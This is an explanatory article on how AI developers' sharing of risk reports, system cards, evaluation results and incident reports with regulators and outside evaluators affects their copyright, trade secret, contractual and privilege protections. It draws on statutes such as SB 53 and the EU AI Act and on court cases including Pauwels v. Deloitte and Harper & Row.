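# How sharing AI safety documents with regulators and auditors affects developers' control over disclosure

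## What do AI developers share, and which rights control it?

Companies that train advanced AI models keep records of the models' risks. These include the results of tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, cases in which a model misbehaved, and the company's reasons for thinking a release is safe enough. Companies publish some of this material and show other parts only to selected regulators, government testing institutes, and private organisations that check their work. Sharing with outsiders is becoming more common. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an AI safety accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The signatories pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). *White House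 says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have since agreed to hire one by 31 December, though the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

A company that shares an unpublished document may fear losing its copyright, the legal protection of its trade secrets, or control over what the public reads. How justified that fear is depends on what the document contains, who receives it, and what duties the recipient has.

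### The documents, and how much of them the public sees

The safety framework, a company's standing policy for finding and limiting catastrophic risks, is the most public of these documents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually cited as SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish one. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations and that a developer counts as large if it earns more than $500 million a year.

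Developers also publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests, abilities and risks. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to post a transparency report before it releases a model, and the law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can serve as that report. The statute lets developers redact, or remove, passages from these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

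A risk report is a developer's written assessment of the dangers its models pose and the safeguards against them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to publishing one every three to six months. Each report covers the threats considered, test results, safeguards and the risk Anthropic thinks remains. Risk reports tend to exist in two versions, and Anthropic gives the full text to at least 200 employees and a redacted one to the public. The policy lists four grounds for redaction (legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy) and allows others. In the first report under this policy, the *Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic withheld one appendix entirely, including its title.

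Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model Claude Opus 4.6 gives two reasons for omitting text. The text would either help people misuse the model or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree that the public benefit doesn't justify. Only the commercial reason concerns property, so a developer may have a good reason to withhold a passage without having an intellectual property right that covers it.

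Safety cases overlap with risk reports. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer can publish the argument and keep some of the evidence to itself.

Much of that evidence consists of raw evaluation results. Evaluators typically give a model questions or scenarios and analyse what it does. This produces scores, long transcripts and often the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. The scores tend to appear in system cards, while most of the transcripts stay inside the company unless an evaluator needs them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside testers early versions of models, selected evaluation results and, for several organisations, direct access to chains of thought. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI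 each gave METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Developers share more than finished documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on evidence that included five passages Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A company can easily overlook drafts and answers when deciding what to mark as confidential, and they can reveal more than the report they concern.

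Developers send incident reports to the state, not to the public. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the report's contents include a short, plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Developers also send the office their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025).

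Technical documentation is mainly a European category. The European Union's AI Act requires the maker of a general-purpose model to keep an up-to-date description of the model and give it to businesses that want to build the model into their own products. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, an EU training text on data protection and AI, reproduces the description's minimum contents, including the model's architecture, number of parameters and information about its training data.

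### Who receives them, and whether the developer has a choice

Regulators can demand documents from AI developers. In the EU, a data protection authority can order a company to provide any information it needs for its work. The bodies that supervise products under the AI Act can in certain cases obtain the documentation, data sets and source code of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A company that fails to supply requested information risks a penalty for that alone. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53.

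Government testing institutes work by agreement with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, had signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. By November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) was using a new name for the centre, abbreviated CAISSI. Developers often give the centre models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from across government may take part, so staff at several agencies may see what a developer shares under its agreement with the centre.

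An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary route for early federal access to the most capable models. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* lists confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure protections among the conditions. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much these protect developers, because the White House finalised the framework in August but did not release it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September.

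Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent, so they can refuse it more easily than a regulator with the power to demand documents. In 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them, and Anthropic did not give the institute the model Mythos 5.1 (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

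Evaluators are outside organisations that test models or review a company's safety practices under contract. Those that check against a stated standard are usually called auditors. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of the sabotage report and other materials for its review. Since October 2026, METR has also been an embedded evaluator, with staff working inside Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. But they are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

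Compelled and voluntary sharing differ mainly in who sets the terms. A developer that shares by choice can negotiate first, send less, or refuse. One that shares under a statute must accept the protections the legislature wrote, and can decide only how to draft the document and which passages to mark as secret. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a company would think hard before breaking a pledge to the President with a deadline attached, even though the pledge is legally voluntary.

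### What copyright, trade secret law, contract and privilege cover

Copyright arises automatically when someone writes a text, whether or not anyone publishes it, and an employer normally owns what its staff write for their jobs. The owner can object when others copy or distribute the text. Copyright covers the wording and things like diagrams, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the facts, ideas and methods in the text. For example, if a risk report states that a model refused 94 of 100 dangerous requests, an outsider may infringe copyright by copying out the page, but not by writing "it refused all but six".

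Trade secret law protects the substance that copyright does not cover. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret, such as marking documents, limiting access and having recipients sign confidentiality agreements. The law forbids getting the information by improper means, or using or disclosing it in breach of a duty, but it allows a rival to arrive at the same design through its own research. The owner loses the right once the information is generally known, regardless of who was to blame. Whether showing a secret to a few outsiders ends the right depends largely on the duties they owe.

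A confidentiality duty is an obligation not to disclose information received in confidence or use it for other purposes. The AI Act imposes this duty on the authorities that enforce it, with particular attention to intellectual property and trade secrets. EU data protection law requires officials to keep professional secrecy even after they leave office. Private evaluators usually take on the duty by contract.

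Contract is the most flexible source of control because the parties can agree to keep almost anything confidential, including facts that no intellectual property right covers. The excerpts that OpenAI has published from its agreements treat both the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. But a contract binds only those who sign it. If an evaluator's employee passes a report to a journalist, the evaluator may have breached the contract, but the developer can't enforce it against the journalist. The developer then has to rely on copyright, if the journalist reprints the text, or on trade secret law, which can apply to someone who knew that the information came from a breach of confidence.

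Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice, so courts and opponents normally cannot demand them. It does not protect the underlying facts, and a company cannot hide an incident by describing it to its lawyer. At least under American law, a client who shows the advice to an outsider will often lose the privilege, which is probably why Anthropic keeps privileged material from METR. Anthropic's policy also allows it to withhold passages from external reviewers where sharing them would endanger its legal right to treat them as confidential, though Anthropic expects this to be uncommon. The policy does not specify what kind of information this covers, but lawyers' advice is the obvious candidate.

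### An example report

Suppose a frontier developer has written an unpublished 60-page risk report containing test scores, details of the model's architecture, an account of an incident and a description of planned safeguards. The developer's copyright covers all 60 pages, but how much that protection is worth, and whether trade secret law adds to it, varies with the content.

| Content | Copyright covers | Trade secret claim |
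|---|---|---|
| Test scores | The commentary, and perhaps the arrangement of the tables | Possible while the scores are unpublished, if rivals could profit from them |
| Architecture details | The description and diagrams, but not the design | Strong |
| Incident account | The narrative, but not the events | Weak, apart from technical details |
| Planned safeguards | The text of the plan, but not the methods | Arguable |

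Architecture details are the easiest to justify keeping secret, since a competitor could save time and money by learning them. Even so, how closely a developer guards them depends on who is asking. Anthropic withholds its architecture from an evaluator that has six people in Anthropic's offices. The AI Act, however, requires a model's maker to describe the architecture to businesses that build on the model, though presumably in far less detail.

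The incident account may be the part the developer least wants published, but it is also the part to which the developer has the weakest claim. Information does not become a trade secret because its release would be embarrassing, though details of how an attacker got past a particular defence might qualify. If the company's lawyers wrote a separate memorandum on liability, privilege would cover the memorandum but not the events themselves.

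The planned safeguards are harder to classify as trade secrets, because trade secret law requires economic value and keeping safeguards secret may help more against attackers than against competitors. A developer could argue that disclosing a safeguard it spent heavily to design would save a rival the same expense. For test scores, the argument depends on timing, because scores that will appear in next month's system card are secret only until then.

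Developers rely heavily on contracts when the recipient is an evaluator because a single confidentiality agreement could cover all four kinds of content. Such an agreement does not settle what the recipient should be allowed to see or publish. According to Reuters, the main difficulty in the negotiations is that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks. In the example report, the architecture section might explain why a certain safeguard fails.

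### Keeping a right and keeping control

An owner who shares a document can keep a legal right over it but be unable in practice to prevent its publication, or can lose that right and still be able to prevent publication.

Suppose someone leaks the example report and a newspaper obtains it. The developer still owns the copyright and can object if the newspaper prints all 60 pages. But it cannot use copyright to stop the newspaper from reporting the scores and the incident in its own words. Since those are what readers would want to know, the developer has lost most of its control over disclosure.

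The opposite happens when an evaluator learns of the incident under contract. The developer has no copyright in the events and probably no trade secret in them. But if the agreement requires written approval before the evaluator publishes, as OpenAI's published excerpts do, the developer can still block publication of the account. NPR describes the relationship between developer and evaluator as lopsided. The developer often chooses who carries out the next review, which gives the evaluator another reason to be careful.

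Government recipients can also pass a document to new readers without breaking a promise. California's attorney general or its Office of Emergency Services may share an incident report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Goodwin notes that they must first consider the risk to the developer's trade secrets, but they do not need the developer's consent. The developer keeps its copyright and may well keep its trade secrets, but it no longer decides who reads the report.

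## Does sharing a document end trade secret protection?

A developer can share a document with a regulator or an evaluator without losing trade secret protection, provided that the recipient owes a duty of confidence and the developer has taken sensible precautions. Developers mostly put that protection at risk by sharing documents carelessly. Some of the information they want to keep confidential, however, was never a trade secret.

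### The legal test

American federal law defines a trade secret in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in federal court under that definition. The definition covers almost any business, scientific or technical information, including plans, methods and code. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*, divides the definition into three elements: actual secrecy, reasonable measures, and value that comes from the secrecy.

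Until 2016, whether information was secret under the statute depended on what "the public" knew. Congress then replaced "the public" with a reference to people who can obtain economic value from the information, so secrecy now depends on what rivals know.

The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law for the states, uses nearly the same test. Every state except New York has adopted its definition, according to vLex's *New York Trade Secrets*. The drafters' comments, which WIPO (the World Intellectual Property Organization) publishes with the text, give the example of a method of casting metal. If foundries know the method, it is not a secret, even if nobody else knows it. Similarly, few companies could use the architecture of a leading AI model, so if those few learned it, it would no longer be a secret, even if the public still didn't know it.

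The European Union had no common definition until the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), as Dubey (2026), in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union*, explains. Article 2 has three requirements:

- People in the circles that normally deal with such information don't generally know it or have ready access to it, "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components".
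- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The first requirement helps a developer whose report assembles facts that are individually familiar, because the combination can still be secret.

WIPO notes that the EU definition follows the wording of Article 39.2 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Article 39.3 covers test data that companies submit to governments, but the text, which the Japan Patent Office reproduces, applies only where a government requires the data before it will approve pharmaceuticals or agricultural chemicals that use new chemical entities. It does not cover AI evaluation results, so AI developers must rely on the general definition.

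### Secrecy is relative

An owner can share a trade secret with some people without losing protection. The comments to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act call the standard "relative secrecy" and accept controlled disclosure to employees and licensees. The same reasoning extends to an evaluator who has promised confidentiality. But the US Supreme Court held in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, a 1984 case about pesticide data, that disclosure to people who have no duty of confidentiality extinguishes the owner's property right.

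The duty of secrecy can come from a statute instead of a signed contract, because both American laws cover a person who acquired the secret in circumstances that gave rise to such a duty, and the EU Directive covers breach of a confidentiality agreement "or any other duty".

The recipient's conduct can also help preserve trade secret protection. Holland & Knight (2020), discussing a case under Pennsylvania's version of the Uniform Act, concludes that a nondisclosure agreement may not always be necessary. A claim can survive if the government or its main contractor protected the secret and accepted the owner's restrictive legend, a printed notice limiting how recipients may use the document. This is useful to a company that has already shared a document without a proper agreement, but it would be a poor plan to rely on because protection would depend on how the recipient behaved.

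### Documents sent without a promise or a mark

*Sepro Corporation v. Florida Department of Environmental Protection* (Florida First District Court of Appeal, 2003) is close to a controlled experiment, because the same company gave the same agency both marked and unmarked documents. SePRO had a contract to help clear an invasive water weed from Florida lakes and gave the department studies and treatment plans. It stamped some of the documents "confidential" but only asked a department employee orally to treat the others the same way. Another company, Griffin, then made a public records request for the documents.

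The court held that the unmarked documents had lost any protection. It reasoned that a conversation with a state employee does not stop the agency from giving the papers to whoever asks. SePRO had also written to the department to claim trade secrets, but only after the request arrived. The stamped documents kept their protection because a witness had also shown that they met the definition of a trade secret. SePRO conceded that marking a document does not make its contents a trade secret.

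Florida has an unusually strong open-records policy, so the rule might be less strict elsewhere. In *Pauwels v. Deloitte LLP* (2023), the Second Circuit reached a similar result in a dispute between private parties, and that case is more worrying for a developer that deals with auditors. Andre Pauwels, an independent consultant, built a model for valuing energy investments and sent spreadsheets containing it to five people at the Bank of New York Mellon. Two of them promised orally that the bank would not share it. Pauwels put his initials on most of the spreadsheets but did not label them confidential, encrypt them or protect them with a password. The bank later hired Deloitte, told Pauwels that the firm would review and audit the bank's procedures, and gave Deloitte 11 of the spreadsheets. Pauwels alleged that Deloitte copied the model.

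The court upheld the dismissal of his trade secret claims against both companies. Three of the five recipients had not promised confidentiality. The other two had, but they were free to share the spreadsheets inside the bank, where up to a hundred people could work on a single deal, and Pauwels had not shown that they had authority to bind the bank. Deloitte had not used improper means, since the bank had given it the files. Pauwels kept a claim against the bank for unjust enrichment. The court applied New York law and ruled before any trial, on his complaint alone, but its reasons would apply readily to a developer that relies on an informal understanding with two people at an evaluator.

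An owner who is careful with most disclosures may still lose trade secret protection by being careless with the rest. The inventor Gal-Or showed his aircraft engine technology to several branches of the US military and to contractors. Seyfarth Shaw's *Protected status of trade secrets may be lost* (2013) reports that he sometimes obtained a confidentiality agreement, sometimes used a restrictive legend, and sometimes did neither. The court dismissed his trade secret claims. The Court of Federal Claims' *Gal-Or v. USA* (2013) describes one listener who had invited him to explain the inventions but avoided signing anything.

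### Is information given to government automatically protected?

Baker Botts' *When Algorithms Meet Regulators* warns AI companies that confidential information they share with government agencies is "not automatically protected". In the firm's view, protection depends on assurances of confidentiality and on the context. This is right about American agencies, as SePRO's unmarked papers illustrate, but giving a secret to an agency does not by itself forfeit it. The decisions the firm cites, including Monsanto, concern what a company can expect of the agency that holds its data, and they don't hold that competitors are free to use data once it has been submitted.

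*Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), a dispute over driverless cars, shows how a company can keep its protection. Waymo applied to the department for a permit and marked both its application and its answers to follow-up questions as confidential business information. When someone requested the file, Waymo supplied a redacted copy, and released a little more after the requester objected. The department then told Waymo that it would hand over the whole file unredacted unless a court stopped it. The Sacramento County Superior Court issued a preliminary injunction, finding that Waymo was very likely to win. Marking the papers preserved Waymo's claim, but the company still had to go to court to enforce it.

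A restrictive marking does not by itself stop an agency from passing a document on. In *U.S. Marine, Inc. v. United States* (2013), the Navy gave contractors detailed drawings of a special-operations boat without the builder's consent, although the drawings carried a limited-rights legend. A district court awarded damages for misappropriation, but the appeals court vacated the award because the case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. The courts were still settling which court should hear the case nine years after the Navy's 2004 research grant.

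The default in Europe is more favourable to the developer. The Directive does not affect laws that require companies to give secrets to authorities or that let authorities publish what they hold. But it also states that it does not release authorities from their duties of confidentiality, such as the one in the AI Act. An authority that receives documents under the Act therefore has a duty of confidentiality from the outset, though the developer must still be able to show that it took reasonable steps of its own to keep them secret.

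### What counts as reasonable measures

Winston & Strawn's *EU Trade Secrets Directive* points out that the Directive does not list the steps that count as reasonable. The American definition does not list them either. According to the comments to the Uniform Act, courts do not require owners to take extreme or unduly expensive precautions. They do look at the steps an owner could easily have taken.

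Marking is the easiest of these steps, and the mark should appear on every page. An article co-written by Peterson describes a company, Xerxe, that put a restrictive legend on the title page of a proposal to the US government but not on each sheet it wanted to protect. Federal procurement rules required both, so its claim failed. Those rules apply only to certain proposals, but unmarked pages are a risk in any document because people copy and forward single pages. Identifying which passages are secret also helps. If a developer simply stamps all 60 pages of a risk report, including material it has already published, the recipient can't tell what needs protecting.

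A developer should claim confidentiality in writing when it delivers a document. The trial judge in SePRO's case had asked only whether the company marked its papers before the records request, but the appeal court used stricter wording, requiring written notice "upon delivery". In *Cubic Transp. Systems v. Miami-Dade County*, another Florida case, the court described a claim made after delivery as legally ineffectual. The developer should repeat the claim with every later submission, including drafts and answers to evaluators' questions, which engineers may not think to mark as confidential.

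Naming the recipients addresses the weakness that defeated the claim in Pauwels. The agreement should bind the evaluator as an organisation, list the people who may read the document, and require the same promise from anyone added later. The Uniform Act's comments include limiting access to those who need to know among the measures courts have accepted.

On-site reading and secure devices let a developer show a document without giving up a copy. ALFA International's *Trade Secrets* lists restricting the rooms where people work with secret information and locking the premises among the measures that courts may weigh. METR's staff at Anthropic similarly work on Anthropic's hardware. But physical and technical security can't replace a duty of confidence, because someone who reads about a model's architecture in a locked room can still remember it. Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit rejects DTSA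 claim due to weak software licensing agreement* describes a case brought by Turret Labs, which supplied cargo software to Lufthansa. Turret Labs listed extensive security measures for the software, but its federal trade secret claim failed because it had not alleged that Lufthansa or other users had agreed to confidentiality.

Requiring recipients to return or delete documents limits how long copies stay exposed. None of the decisions above depended on such a requirement, so it probably matters more for preventing leaks than for winning lawsuits. *How to Keep Trade Secrets Secret When Regulators Expect AI Transparency* (Suarez and Haie, 2025) recommends audit rights, which would let a developer check that the recipient has kept to the agreed protections. It also suggests encryption, access controls and limits on what recipients may use the information for. Developers can negotiate such terms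 much more easily with an evaluator than with a regulator, and a public agency may be legally required to keep the records it receives.

### What a later leak does

A leak can end a trade secret even if the owner was not at fault, which is why the Uniform Act counts unauthorised disclosure as misappropriation. According to the Directive's preamble, the owner cannot return to its earlier position after public disclosure. The law therefore offers the owner compensation and, for a time, some control over those who acted wrongfully.

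That control comes mainly from injunctions. Under the Uniform Act, a court should lift an injunction once the secret no longer exists, but may keep it in force a little longer to cancel the wrongdoer's head start. The Directive's preamble adds that no order should be enforceable if the information became public and the defendant didn't cause it. If an evaluator's employee sold a model's architecture to a rival, a court could stop the rival from using it. Once the design became common knowledge in the industry, other companies could use it freely.

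The other remedy is damages, which federal law allows for the owner's loss and the wrongdoer's gain, or else as a reasonable royalty. A court can award up to twice that amount on top if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious. In one case, Spectrum, a manufacturer, shared designs for bomb-assembly equipment with the US Air Force under a research agreement. A Department of Energy presentation on the case shows that the Air Force could pass proprietary information only to its employees and contractors, and only under a written confidentiality agreement. The Court of Federal Claims (2011) recorded that the Air Force had repeatedly released it to people outside those terms. The court treated the information as a lost asset and set damages at what a willing buyer would have paid for it, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Court of Federal Claims details how to compute damages for misappropriation*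 (2011). Unlike the US government, a nonprofit evaluator that leaked a leading developer's architecture almost certainly could not pay such a sum.

If a few pages of a document leak, the rest can remain secret, and someone who receives a file by mistake may still become liable for using it after learning that it contains trade secrets. In the United States, however, an owner who discloses a secret by accident may lose protection. Under the Uniform Act's comments, protection survives only if the accident did not amount to a failure to make reasonable efforts to keep the information secret. The Second Circuit's decision in Pauwels also quotes an older rule that even accidental disclosure ends protection.

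### Why scores and bad findings may not qualify

A duty of confidence can preserve trade secret protection for information in a shared document, but only if the information is valuable because rivals do not know it. Much of what a risk report contains may not meet that requirement.

Developers do have one good argument for treating unfavourable findings as trade secrets. Under the comments to the Uniform Act, a trade secret can include negative information, such as expensive research proving that a process does not work, because a competitor could save money by learning of the failure. If a developer spent months on a method of training a model to refuse dangerous requests and found that users could easily get round it, that result could well be a trade secret.

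A bare score is harder to defend as a trade secret. Once a model is on sale, anyone can run the same public test on it, and the Directive expressly treats testing a publicly available product as a lawful way to acquire information. American law likewise excludes information that others can readily ascertain by proper means. Scores from an unreleased model, a version without its safeguards, or a private set of questions are better candidates for protection because outsiders can't reproduce them. Even then, the developer has to explain how a competitor would use the score. Marks Gray's *Public Record or Trade Secret?* (2018) points out that not all data a government obtains from a company qualifies, and illustrates this with a dispute over Uber's pick-ups at a Florida airport and the fees it owed for them.

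The hardest question is whether findings that are merely embarrassing can be trade secrets. Disclosure might drive away the developer's customers or bring on an investigation, but that harm doesn't come from a rival using the information. The American definition covers value from "disclosure or use", so a developer could argue that a rival might profit by publicising the finding. A court would probably require more than that, because otherwise almost any damaging fact about a company would be a trade secret.

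The Directive's preamble gives developers more grounds for claiming trade secrecy. It treats information as commercially valuable if disclosing it is likely to harm the holder's business or financial interests, strategic position or ability to compete, which could include some bad safety results. But the preamble also calls for a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and Article 5 denies a remedy against someone who reveals misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. A developer might persuade a European court that a bad finding is a trade secret and still have no remedy against the person who disclosed it.

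Waymo's case shows how such claims can succeed. The material it withheld included its plans for handling emergencies and analysing collisions, according to Engadget's *Court rules that Waymo can keep its robotaxi emergency protocols a secret*. Gizmodo's *Court Lets Waymo Keep Its Secrets* said that the redactions, some of which concerned potential injuries, looked more like embarrassing information than trade secrets. California's trade secret privilege does not apply where it would conceal fraud or work injustice, but the judge had no evidence of either. The department did not oppose the injunction, and the requester never intervened, which the Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) identified as a key factor. The ruling is therefore weak authority for treating safety findings as trade secrets, and better evidence that a detailed claim tends to win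 when nobody contests it.

### The example report, sent in two ways

Suppose the developer sends the example report to an American evaluator. In the careful version, the developer marks every page as confidential, identifies the passages it claims as secrets, and has the evaluator sign a confidentiality agreement. Three named reviewers read the report on the developer's laptops. In the careless version, an engineer emails the unmarked file to a contact at the evaluator without an agreement.

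| Content | Marked, under a duty of confidence | Emailed unmarked, with no duty |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Protected until published, if rivals could use them and couldn't reproduce them | Any protection probably lost |
| Architecture details | Protected | Protection probably lost |
| Incident account | Bare events not protected; technical details may be | Bare events not protected; protection for technical details probably lost |
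| Planned safeguards | Protected where the design would save a rival time or money | Any protection probably lost |

The difference between the two versions matters mostly for the architecture details. In the careless version, competitors might not learn them for years if the evaluator's contact happens to be discreet. But if the contact later described the design to a rival, the developer would have to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable measures to keep the design secret, and the email would be the most obvious evidence against it. Trade secret law adds little protection for the incident account in either version, so the careful version protects that account mainly through the contract.

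If a developer emailed its architecture without a confidentiality marking or agreement, the consequences would depend on the recipient. A state agency with public records rules like Florida's could have to release the file to anyone who asked. An authority enforcing the EU's AI Act would already owe a duty of confidentiality, so the missing agreement would matter much less, but the developer might struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the architecture secret when it sent the file unmarked.

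## Does sharing an unpublished document weaken copyright?

A developer keeps its copyright in a risk report whether it sends the report to one regulator or posts it online, and even if the report leaks, because copyright doesn't depend on secrecy. The developer may, however, lose its trade secrets if an engineer emails an unmarked report to an outsider. Copyright covers only the report's wording, so it is a poor way to keep the contents secret.

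### When does a document count as published?

American copyright law treats published and unpublished works differently, so it matters whether sending a report to a regulator publishes it. Section 101 of the Copyright Act defines publication as distributing copies to the public by selling, giving away, renting or lending them. Offering copies to a group for further distribution, public performance or public display also counts. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Publication* (2014), a chapter of its registration manual, defines distribution to the public as giving copies to someone who is under no express or implied restriction on disclosing the contents. A regulator or evaluator that has agreed to confidentiality is under such a restriction.

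Courts call this kind of sharing a limited publication, and it does not count as publication. The owner must give the copies to a definite group, for a limited purpose, and without giving recipients any right to copy them or pass them on. One of the Copyright Office's examples is a research paper that only the participants in a seminar may use. Marking a copy "Confidential" helps, as it does with trade secrets, because it is evidence that the owner restricted the copy.

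This doctrine mattered much more when courts first developed it, because under the law in force until 1978, an author who published a work without a copyright notice usually lost all rights in it. In *Public Affairs Associates, Inc. v. Rickover* (1960), the D.C. Circuit considered speeches by Hyman Rickover, the admiral in charge of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion. He had sent copies to the press, to event sponsors in batches of about 50, and to anyone who asked. The court held that he had given the speeches to the public. It contrasted them with a song whose owner had sent some 2,000 copies to broadcasters and musicians but kept the copyright, because nothing had suggested to the recipients that they could use the song without a licence. The Supreme Court later vacated the judgment because the factual record was inadequate, but the comparison still shows that the terms on which an owner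 hands out copies can matter more than the number of copies.

Today an owner who publishes by mistake keeps the copyright. The careless email in the previous section is a borderline case of publication. The evaluator's contact had promised nothing, but a court might infer a restriction from the circumstances. Even if the court decided that the developer had published the report, the developer would keep the copyright.

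Two other rules help a developer keep a shared document unpublished. Distribution without the owner's authority is not publication, so a leaked report remains legally unpublished however many people read it. Showing people a document without giving them a copy is not publication either, so evaluators can read a report on the developer's laptops without changing its status.

### Registration and remedies

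Publication affects what a copyright owner can recover in court. The owner of an American work must register it before suing for infringement. The owner can claim statutory damages and attorney's fees only if they registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of first publication. Statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss, can reach $150,000 for wilful infringement of one work.

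That three-month grace period does not help a developer whose unpublished report leaks. Unless the developer had registered the report before the leak, it would have to prove its actual losses or the infringer's profits to recover damages. Neither is likely to be large, because nobody sells risk reports. The developer could still register after the leak and ask for an injunction.

Registering every confidential report in advance would solve this problem but could expose the reports' contents. An applicant must deposit a copy with the Copyright Office, and the public can inspect registered deposits, as the U.S. Department of Justice noted in *Copyrighted Materials and the FOIA* (1983). The Office has special deposit rules for secure tests, such as admissions exams kept in locked storage, and applicants can request special treatment for other works. A developer would need to arrange such treatment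 before registering a report that contains its model's architecture.

### Fair use of an unpublished document

In American law, fair use lets people copy copyrighted text without permission for purposes such as criticism, news reporting and research. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the work's market or value.

The leading case on unpublished works is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Harper & Row, Publishers, Inc. v. Nation Enterprises* (1985). In 1979 someone secretly gave *The Nation* magazine the manuscript of former President Gerald Ford's memoirs. The magazine hurriedly published a 2,250-word article that included 300 to 400 words of Ford's text. *Time* had agreed to pay $25,000 for the right to print the first excerpts. It then cancelled the deal and refused to pay the second half.

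The Supreme Court held that the quotations were not fair use. An author has a right to decide whether and when a text first appears, and that right ordinarily outweighs a claim of fair use. The publishers had also required everyone who saw the manuscript to sign a confidentiality agreement. The quotations were a tiny part of the book, but they came from its most powerful passages and made up 13% of the article. *The Nation* argued that the public had a strong interest in reading Ford's words about pardoning Richard Nixon. The court answered that the magazine could have reported everything it learned from the manuscript without using Ford's sentences. It added that it did not mean to let owners abuse copyright "as an instrument to suppress facts".

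Lower courts then applied the decision strictly, and in 1992 Congress amended the fair use section so that a court may find fair use of an unpublished work after considering all four factors. Unpublished status still counts in the owner's favour, so a developer has a somewhat stronger claim over a risk report's wording if it keeps the report confidential than if it publishes it.

### What can American governments copy?

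A regulator has to copy a document to use it, and may have to copy it again for a member of the public who requests it. The U.S. Department of Justice argued that copyright alone does not justify refusing a Freedom of Information Act request. It cited a ruling that the Act covered copyrighted photographs of the scene of Martin Luther King's assassination because the FBI held them.

The department reasoned that if releasing a document would substantially harm its market, the agency can usually withhold it under the exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information. Otherwise, copying the document for a requester is a "defensible" fair use. By this reasoning, copyright adds almost no protection for a risk report, which has no market to harm, so the developer has to rely on the exemption.

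Part of the guidance's reasoning is outdated. The department called public access to information the "overriding consideration" in fair use. Two years later, in the Ford case, the Supreme Court refused to give texts less protection merely because they matter to the public. A copyright owner could therefore contest the department's view, but would probably gain little, since federal law limits a copyright claim against the US government to money.

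Copyright owners have had more success in stopping a state from forcing disclosure. In 1979 New York passed a law to open standardised tests to public scrutiny, which required test makers to file their questions and answers with the state's education commissioner, along with studies and statistical reports about the tests. The filings became public records. The Association of American Medical Colleges, which owned a medical school admissions test of about 300 questions, sued, arguing that federal copyright law overrode the state law.

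A trial judge agreed and permanently barred New York from enforcing the disclosure rules against the association. The Second Circuit reversed that judgment in *Association of American Medical Colleges v. Cuomo* (1991), but accepted that federal law overrides a state law that facilitates copyright infringement. The question was whether the disclosures were fair use. New York's public, noncommercial purpose favoured the state, but the test was unpublished and the law required disclosure of nearly all of it, which favoured the association. The appeals judges disagreed with the trial court about the last factor, harm to the test's value, because an expert for New York had testified that the association might be able to reuse questions after their release. They sent the case back to the trial court and kept the disclosure rules on hold in the meantime.

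Judge Mahoney, who dissented in part, doubted that the two laws conflicted. In his view, a state could require a test maker to give up some copyright protection in exchange for the privilege of offering its exam there. If courts adopted that view, a state could presumably impose similar conditions on developers that offer AI models to its residents.

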